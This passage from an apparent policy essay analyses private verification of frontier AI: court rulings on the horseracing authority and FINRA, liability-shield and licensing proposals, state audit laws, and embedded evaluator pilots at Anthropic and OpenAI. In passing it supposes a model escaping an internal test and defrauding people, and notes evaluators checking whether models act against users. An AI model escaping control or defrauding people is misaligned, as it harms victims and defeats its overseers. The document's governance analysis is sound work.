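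But the national rate had been falling long before the authority existed, from 2.00 in 2009 to 1.53 in 2019. The tracks outside the system are a poor comparison group, because many are in states that fought the law in court, and they may have less money for veterinary checks and track maintenance. The headline rate also covers only deaths within three days of a race and excludes training deaths, which the authority reports separately.

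The figures are still better evidence than exists for FINRA or INPO, because they cover the same outcome at tracks that were under the rules and tracks that remained outside them. An AI body could publish a similar comparison if it defined serious incidents in advance and collected reports from companies that had not joined, though it would have far fewer cases to count.

### Why the courts object to private power

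The private nondelegation doctrine comes largely from two coal cases. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners' representatives fix hours and wages for everyone in the industry, including competitors who had not agreed. In 1940 it upheld a law under which boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices, because a federal commission made the final decision and could approve, reject or change the proposals.

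In 2022, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled that the original racing law failed this test. The FTC could check only whether the authority's proposed rules were consistent with the law, not whether they were wise. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the authority's choice. Within weeks of the ruling, Congress gave the FTC power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the rules, copying the SEC's power over FINRA. All three appeals courts that have considered the amended law agree that it fixed the rule-making problem, according to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026).

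Federal appeals courts disagree about enforcement. The authority and a private unit that works for it can investigate people, demand records, search barns, impose fines and ask a court for an injunction. The FTC can review a penalty only after it is imposed. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, upheld this arrangement in 2023. In 2024 the Eighth Circuit also upheld it, but the Fifth Circuit struck it down.

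In June 2025 the Supreme Court told all three courts to reconsider in light of its decision in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. In that case, the Court upheld an arrangement in which a private company helps the telecommunications regulator run a subsidy fund. It did so because the company made no policy, the regulator appointed its board and approved its budget, and anyone the company harmed could ask the regulator for a fresh review.

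The Sixth Circuit upheld the racing law again in December. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote that the authority "lacks the final say over rulemaking and enforcement" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional*, 2025). In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit again reached the opposite conclusion about enforcement, in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*. Judge Duncan's opinion compares the authority to a club of car enthusiasts that stops speeding drivers and writes tickets, and reasons that the club is enforcing the law even if the mayor can cancel a ticket later.

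One of Duncan's real examples is a veterinarian who forgot two buckets of a newly banned substance in a trailer. Private investigators searched the trailer, and the authority imposed a $5,000 fine and a 14-month ban. Nobody had tried to give the substance to a horse. An FTC judge upheld the penalty, and the commission declined to review it.

The Sixth Circuit answers that the FTC could write rules requiring its approval before a search or a lawsuit. Duncan replies that an agency can't use a rule to take back powers that Congress gave to someone else.

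The government also defends the law. Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026), in *Brief for the Federal Respondents*, give the example of a jockey whom the authority punishes for using the whip too often. The FTC can watch the same video and decide for itself, so the authority has in effect only made a recommendation.

The two examples apply to different parts of an AI body's work. If the body fails a model and the supervisor can repeat the test on the same version, the case is like the race video. If private examiners search a developer's records, the supervisor can't undo the search by reviewing it later. An AI law that left compulsory searches to public officials would be much safer from legal challenge under either court's approach.

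The Fifth Circuit has put its ruling on hold, so the law remains in force in most of its territory. In August the government and the authority asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and Sauer and colleagues urged it to take this case instead of a separate appeal from the Sixth Circuit. By the end of the month, the Court had not decided whether to hear either one.

### Expulsion before review: *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*

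In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered the expulsion of Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage that had, among other things, begun charging customers $5,000 a month to keep an account. Alpine appealed, which put the expulsion on hold. The next year FINRA accused Alpine of continuing to break the rules and opened a fast-track case to expel it, in which the expulsion could take effect before the SEC had reviewed it.

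In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held that expelling a brokerage before the SEC could review the decision was probably unconstitutional, because the brokerage would lose its business at once and a later victory at the SEC might come too late to save it. FINRA could continue its case against Alpine, but it couldn't expel the firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time to seek a review had run out. The ruling was preliminary, and the court did not find FINRA's ordinary penalties unconstitutional. Duncan likewise took no position on whether FINRA is constitutional.

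A ban on releasing a model could do similar damage, since the model may be obsolete after a year's wait for a hearing. But leaving a dangerous model on sale during the review could be worse.

### What a lawful AI body would need

This doctrine largely does not apply to a voluntary body like SAFA, which exercises no government power over companies that refuse to join. It would matter if a law made membership compulsory. Having companies accept the rules by contract would not avoid the problem, because people in racing also have to agree to the authority's rules before they can take part, and Duncan treated that forced agreement as an injury that entitled them to sue.

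The supervisors of the three American bodies have different powers.

| Power | SEC over FINRA | FERC over NERC | FTC over the racing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject a rule as bad policy | Yes | Yes | Yes, since the 2022 amendment |
| Write or change a rule | Yes | No, but it can order a proposal | Yes, since the 2022 amendment |
| Punish a company directly | Yes | Yes | No, in the Fifth Circuit's view |
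| Review penalties | Yes | Yes, before they take effect | Yes, usually afterwards |
| Withdraw the body's role | Yes | Yes | No |

An AI law should first require the supervisor to approve each rule before it binds anyone. The supervisor has to judge whether the rule is good, because the flaw in the original racing law was that it had the supervisor check rules only for consistency with the statute.

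The supervisor should also be able to change a rule or write its own, as it could under Thomas's plan. FERC manages without this power, perhaps because it can reject a standard on policy grounds. But the racing cases make granting this power the safest choice, and the winter standard shows that it is useful in practice.

Finally, the supervisor should review penalties afresh, and should review the most serious ones before they take effect. To satisfy the Fifth Circuit, the supervisor would probably also need to control searches, demands for records and lawsuits from the start.

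For example, suppose the body's testers find that a model on sale gives useful help with making a pathogen. They could send the evidence to the supervisor. The supervisor would have three days to decide whether to suspend the model, and the developer would then get a full hearing within 60 days. A public official would make the decision that hurts the company, using the private body's expertise. The Cato Institute similarly wants Congress to set deadlines for agency review and to decide in advance whether a company may keep a model on the market, with temporary safeguards, while it appeals.

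Such a law would still face the Washington Legal Foundation's argument against FINRA, which the foundation considers unconstitutional however closely the SEC supervises it. The foundation reasons that people who enforce federal law must be officers appointed as the Constitution requires, for instance by the president with the Senate's approval. The Fifth Circuit rejected a similar challenge to the racing authority, partly because the government doesn't appoint the authority's directors, so they are not government officers. Letting a supervisor appoint most of an AI body's board is therefore risky, because the board might then count as part of the government, which would also expose its members to removal by the president.

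### Is a private board more independent after *Slaughter*?

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the FTC because her service did not fit the administration's priorities. The law allowed a president to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the Supreme Court had upheld that limit in 1935. On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 that the dismissal was lawful (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). The Congressional Research Service expects the decision to cover other commissions that bring lawsuits, issue binding rules and decide cases (*Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*). The SEC, which supervises brokers, and FERC, which supervises the power grid, fit that description, so the president can probably dismiss their commissioners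 without cause, as he can those of the FTC, which supervises horse racing.

Thomas, who relies on the private board for independence, would give its members staggered terms of more than four years and let only the board remove them. That removal rule could weaken the law in court. Duncan counted it against the racing authority that only its own board can remove its directors, whereas the SEC can remove FINRA's governors for cause.

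Even if the board members are safe in their jobs, the president can still get their decisions overturned. If the body fails a model from a company the president favours, the president can tell the supervisor to reverse the result, and can dismiss a supervisor who refuses. The president can also use the supervisor's own enforcement power to punish a different company. The private nondelegation doctrine requires the government to have the final say, and after *Slaughter* the president largely controls what the government decides. Gadinis's board would avoid the problem by having no supervisor, but for the same reason it could not lawfully bind a company that refused to take part.

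A private board would still make interference harder to hide, because the supervisor would have to overrule a written finding and, if the statute required it, give reasons that a court could examine. Congress could make the unexplained move against Anthropic's models harder to repeat by guaranteeing the board's right to publish its unclassified findings without the supervisor's permission. A private board could probably keep this power entirely for itself, because publishing a test result binds nobody.

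## Licensed private verifiers as an alternative to a single body

FINRA, INPO and NERC are each the only body of their kind in their field. Under a rival design for AI, the government would license several private verifiers to check developers' safety work, and each developer would choose among them. Supporters expect competition to make verifiers cheaper and more inventive than a monopoly. The danger is that verifiers would compete by being lenient, as credit rating agencies did when issuers chose and paid them.

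### Regulatory markets

The idea comes largely from Hadfield and Clark, who called it "regulatory markets" in their 2023 paper. The government would decide what result it wanted and license private regulators to achieve it. Every company covered would have to hire one of these regulators, but could choose which and switch if another offered a cheaper or better service. Hadfield and Clark expected the regulators to write rules and inspect companies in the usual way, but also to invent new methods, some of which would use AI. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which such a system would regulate.

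For example, the government might require that no more than one in 10,000 attempts by expert testers produce useful help with making a pathogen. One regulator might meet this target by having dangerous material removed from a model's training data, and another by monitoring users' requests. The government would need to know whether the models met the target, though not which method was better. Thomas objects that the government would therefore have to develop and run its own tests, which would duplicate the private regulators' work.

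Waiting to see which regulator's clients cause accidents is not a reliable way to identify careless regulators. If a careless regulator's clients together had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, that regulator would still have about a 90% chance of a clean record after ten years.

### Ball's offer of legal protection

Dean Ball's 2025 paper, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, builds on regulatory markets but would make joining voluntary and give companies an incentive to join. Ball wrote it as a fellow at several organisations, including Fathom, which campaigns for private verifiers. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, lists him as now working at OpenAI.

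Under the plan, a state or federal commission would license private bodies that had the right expertise and could show they were independent of industry. Each body would publish its own safety and security standards, which would hold developers to a higher standard of care than they would otherwise have to meet. A developer could opt in by choosing a body, meeting its standards and passing an annual audit. In return, nobody could sue the developer for harm that a user caused by misusing its model.

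Suppose a criminal uses a certified model to write a program that destroys a hospital's records. The hospital could sue the criminal but not the developer. If the developer had no certificate, a court would decide whether it had taken reasonable care. A certified developer would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would also remain liable for its own use of a model, for instance if the model escaped from an internal test and defrauded people.

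Ball thinks courts are a poor place to set AI safety standards, because judges and juries have no special expertise and plaintiffs go after the richest defendant. For example, Manus, a Chinese AI agent, ran on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. A victim of its mistakes would probably find it easiest to sue Anthropic, regardless of who was most to blame.

That is a fair criticism of lawsuits, but the shield would also leave some victims without compensation, since few criminals could pay for a ruined hospital system. Ball offers a milder version that would fully protect developers only against smaller claims, such as those for less than $500 million in property damage. For larger claims, developers would get either no protection or only a presumption of reasonable care that victims could rebut. The milder version seems better because the largest harms most need a strong deterrent.

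To keep the private bodies strict, the commission could revoke a negligent body's licence, and all of that body's clients would then lose their legal protection. If Companies A and B used the same body, and Company B's model caused a major harm after the body had overseen it poorly, Company A would lose its protection too. Both companies would therefore have a reason to avoid a body known to be lax.

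### Two verifiers and a developer free to switch

Suppose two licensed verifiers, Strict and Lax, charge the same fee. Strict wants three more months of safety work on a new model, which would cost the developer $300 million in delay. Lax would certify the model today. The legal shield is worth $2 billion to the developer, and the unfinished model has a 5% chance of causing major harm.

If the commission revokes Lax's licence only after such a harm, the developer's expected loss from using Lax is 5% of $2 billion, or $100 million. Using Lax saves it $300 million, so it switches. If the commission also retests one in five certified models, chosen at random, and always recognises a lax certificate, the chance that Lax loses its licence rises to 24% (the original 5% plus a fifth of the remaining 95%). The expected loss is then $480 million, which exceeds the saving, so the developer stays with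 Strict.

| What the commission does | Chance that Lax loses its licence | Developer's expected loss | Does switching pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts only after a major harm | 5% | $100 million | Yes |
| Also retests one model in five | 24% | $480 million | No |
| Retests, but revokes only a third of the time | 8% | $160 million | Yes |

The threat of losing the shield in Ball's proposal therefore depends on the random retests, much as honest auditing in Gujarat depended on back-checks. It also depends on a commission willing to act. Revoking Lax's licence would punish clients that had done nothing wrong and leave the industry with a single verifier. The audit profession has had this problem since Arthur Andersen's collapse left only four very large firms. When KPMG admitted in 2005 to selling fraudulent tax shelters, prosecutors agreed not to try it, apparently in part because they did not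 want to destroy another large firm.

Competition between verifiers can also reward strictness. Ball expects a certificate to help developers win large corporate customers, and a bank might prefer a model that a strict verifier had passed. But this works only if customers can tell a strict certificate from a lax one, and investors in AAA mortgage securities couldn't tell which ratings were too lax until the loans went bad.

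Thomas also points out that when a body has very few clients, a careless developer faces little pressure from the others. This could happen with the specialised bodies Ball wants to leave room for, perhaps including one for open-weight models. If a careless developer is Lax's only client, there is no Company A with a reason to complain. Requiring each body to have a minimum number of members would fix this, but Thomas thinks the result would be an SRO in all but name. The small number of frontier developers supports that view, since with about five of them, a minimum of three members would leave room for only one body.

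### What the states have passed

California considered a bill similar to Ball's plan, SB 813, but dropped the plan's central feature. The bill would originally have given a developer immunity from civil lawsuits if a private organisation chosen by the attorney general certified its model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A later version, which the California Assembly analysed, would have created a state commission to write standards. The law Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 includes neither the immunity nor the commission.

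The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to publish criteria for "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them. Developers do not have to hire one. If someone sues a developer, a court can consider an audit as evidence, but the audit does not settle the case. A verifier may charge the company it assesses a market rate if the payment does not depend on the result. It must tell the state each year about relevant changes in its funding. A companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

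The rule on payment stops a company from paying extra for a pass, but not from switching to another verifier the next year. Certified developers get no legal shield, so they would lose little if the state suspended their verifier. California has therefore removed both the reward and the penalty in Ball's proposal. Victims keep their right to sue, but a careless developer has no strong reason to join, and one that does join has no strong reason to choose a strict verifier.

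Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires third-party audits of frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. In July, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described it as the only American AI law that requires such audits. The act also requires that auditors be independent and have access to all the materials they need.

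Other states have been more cautious. Virginia's law, signed in April 2026, only orders a study of independent verifiers (Fathom, 2026), although another version would have licensed them (Legilist, *SB 384*). Connecticut's legislature has passed a bill with a voluntary pilot programme. In Congress, the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would have the federal government license verifiers and require large frontier developers to hire them. This would combine government approval of verifiers, as in California, with compulsory audits, as in Illinois, which no state appears to have done.

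### How outside evaluators work now

Outside evaluators already work inside Anthropic and OpenAI on terms they negotiated with each company. These agreements give an early idea of the terms verifiers might get without legal backing.

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that staff from the non-profit evaluator METR had begun to get "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people would have company equipment and a workspace, and would be able to use internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can require some redactions.

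It soon used that right. In November METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and state which of them depended on redacted evidence. The arrangement passed a real test, because the report caused concern about how quickly Anthropic was automating its work, but outsiders had to take much of the report on trust.

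Sam Altman had also promised employee-like access to OpenAI in September. The agreements announced on November 16 in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* give four assessors less access than that. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information and delay publication. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects many of the terms, and two of the assessors have published their own accounts: Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

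| Assessor at OpenAI | What it may see | Particular limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; six staff for four months | Can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Records of OpenAI's largest training run that uses trial and reward | At first, this one run only |
| Transluce | A handful of models and selected tests of their behaviour, for six weeks | Can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
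| Goodfire | The internal workings of models | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redaction weakens its conclusions. Transluce will give its full report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least some people with authority over the company will see anything withheld from the public.

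Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. Limits on talking to employees matter because at Boeing, the employees who acted for the FAA knew about dangers that never reached the agency. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

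### Evaluators that refuse company money

METR has long had a policy of not charging AI developers for its evaluations, and relies mainly on donations. Transluce, also a non-profit, is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. Other evaluators have closer financial ties to developers. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

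Refusing a fee doesn't make an evaluator financially independent, because testing uses a great deal of computing. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that OpenAI paid for the $400,000 worth of AI processing METR used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI is also covering Transluce's computing costs. Nguyen and colleagues would accept this kind of help, but a developer that pays for the computing can limit how much testing gets done, unless the agreement fixes the amount in advance.

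Access is the more serious form of dependence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued in September that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The terms announced a month later improved METR's right to publish, but no law requires Anthropic to keep giving its evaluators access. OpenAI could end access simply by not renewing its pilots with Apollo and Transluce, which expire after four months and six weeks respectively. Transluce hopes for broader access in early 2027, but the two sides have not settled the details. An evaluator that depends on a company for access risks losing it by being harsh, even if the company doesn't pay it.

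The best protection in the present agreements is the evaluators' right to say publicly what they could not see. Apollo has already used it. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo might be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users. Such a statement embarrasses the company, and readers learn from it not to treat the pilot as a pass, but it doesn't produce the missing evidence. A licensing law would therefore need to give verifiers a legal right to access as well as a certificate.

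### A blueprint with government examiners first

In August 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed much tighter public control of verifiers. Its proposal, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would cover developers that have begun to train a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for their safety frameworks. Developers, CAISI and independent researchers would contribute evidence but would not write the standards.

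ARI distinguishes between checking whether a developer follows its framework and judging whether the framework is good enough. A private verifier could eventually check compliance, but only the government could judge the framework itself. The government's review would stop developers from passing with an undemanding framework.

Verifiers would take on work in three phases, separately for each type of risk. In the first phase, government examiners would do all the work. Once enough qualified verifiers existed, a developer would face two examinations, one by the government and one by a verifier of its choice. In the last phase, the developer would choose one verifier and the government would assign another, while government examiners kept a share of the work. If a country never developed enough qualified verifiers, it could stay in the first phase.

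In the last phase, the developer in the earlier example could still choose Lax, but the government might also assign Strict. If Lax passed the model and Strict failed it, the difference would prompt a review, and Lax could lose its accreditation if it had acted in bad faith. The developer would therefore gain little by choosing the lenient verifier.

Developers would pay verifiers through a fund run by the regulator. ARI also proposes rotating verifiers, restricting staff moves between verifiers and developers, and capping the share of a verifier's income that comes from any one developer. With five developers and two verifiers for each, there would be ten assignments for each type of risk. If fees were equal and the cap were 25%, a verifier with no other income would need at least four clients, so the ten assignments would support only two verifiers. ARI recognises the problem and would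 adjust the cap to the size of the market.

Unlike Ball, ARI would not give developers legal immunity for passing verification. Verifiers might get limited protection from lawsuits while the government examined the same risks, but would lose it once the public depended on their work.

The plan's main weakness is that it needs a large, skilled government staff from the first day, and CAISI has nothing like that. ARI suggests using the special hiring and pay powers of a national laboratory. Government examiners would also answer, directly or indirectly, to the president. ARI limits the most dangerous power, the emergency order against a model, by having the order lapse after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. Had this been the government's only way to stop Anthropic's models in June, it would have had to defend its action before a judge within days. But the president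 could still use export controls instead, as Brookings warns of any new framework.

### One judge or several

A single body makes results easier to compare. If one verifier reports that a model succeeded in 12% of hacking tests and another reports 9% for a rival model, customers can't tell which model is more dangerous unless the tests were equally hard. A single body would use the same tests for both. It would also see every serious incident, whereas three verifiers might each see only a few and miss a pattern. Experts are scarce, so every extra verifier has to recruit from the same small group. Above all, a developer that dislikes a single body's verdict can't switch to another verifier.

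The same monopoly makes mistakes and favouritism more harmful. A company or a president that wants more lenient verdicts has only one board to influence. A leak of the body's secret questions would spoil the tests for every developer, and a danger its staff overlooked could go undetected in every model.

Having several verifiers reduces these risks only if a developer needs certificates from more than one. Suppose each verifier has a 10% chance of missing a serious danger. A developer that needs one certificate has a 10% chance of getting a dangerous model approved, and a higher chance if it knows which verifier is weaker. If it needs two certificates and the verifiers make mistakes independently, the chance falls to 1%. It would fall much less if both verifiers used the same tests or relied on the same information from the company, as INPO and the NRC did at Davis-Besse. A single body could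 get part of this benefit by having two teams test each model separately, but both teams would answer to the same board.
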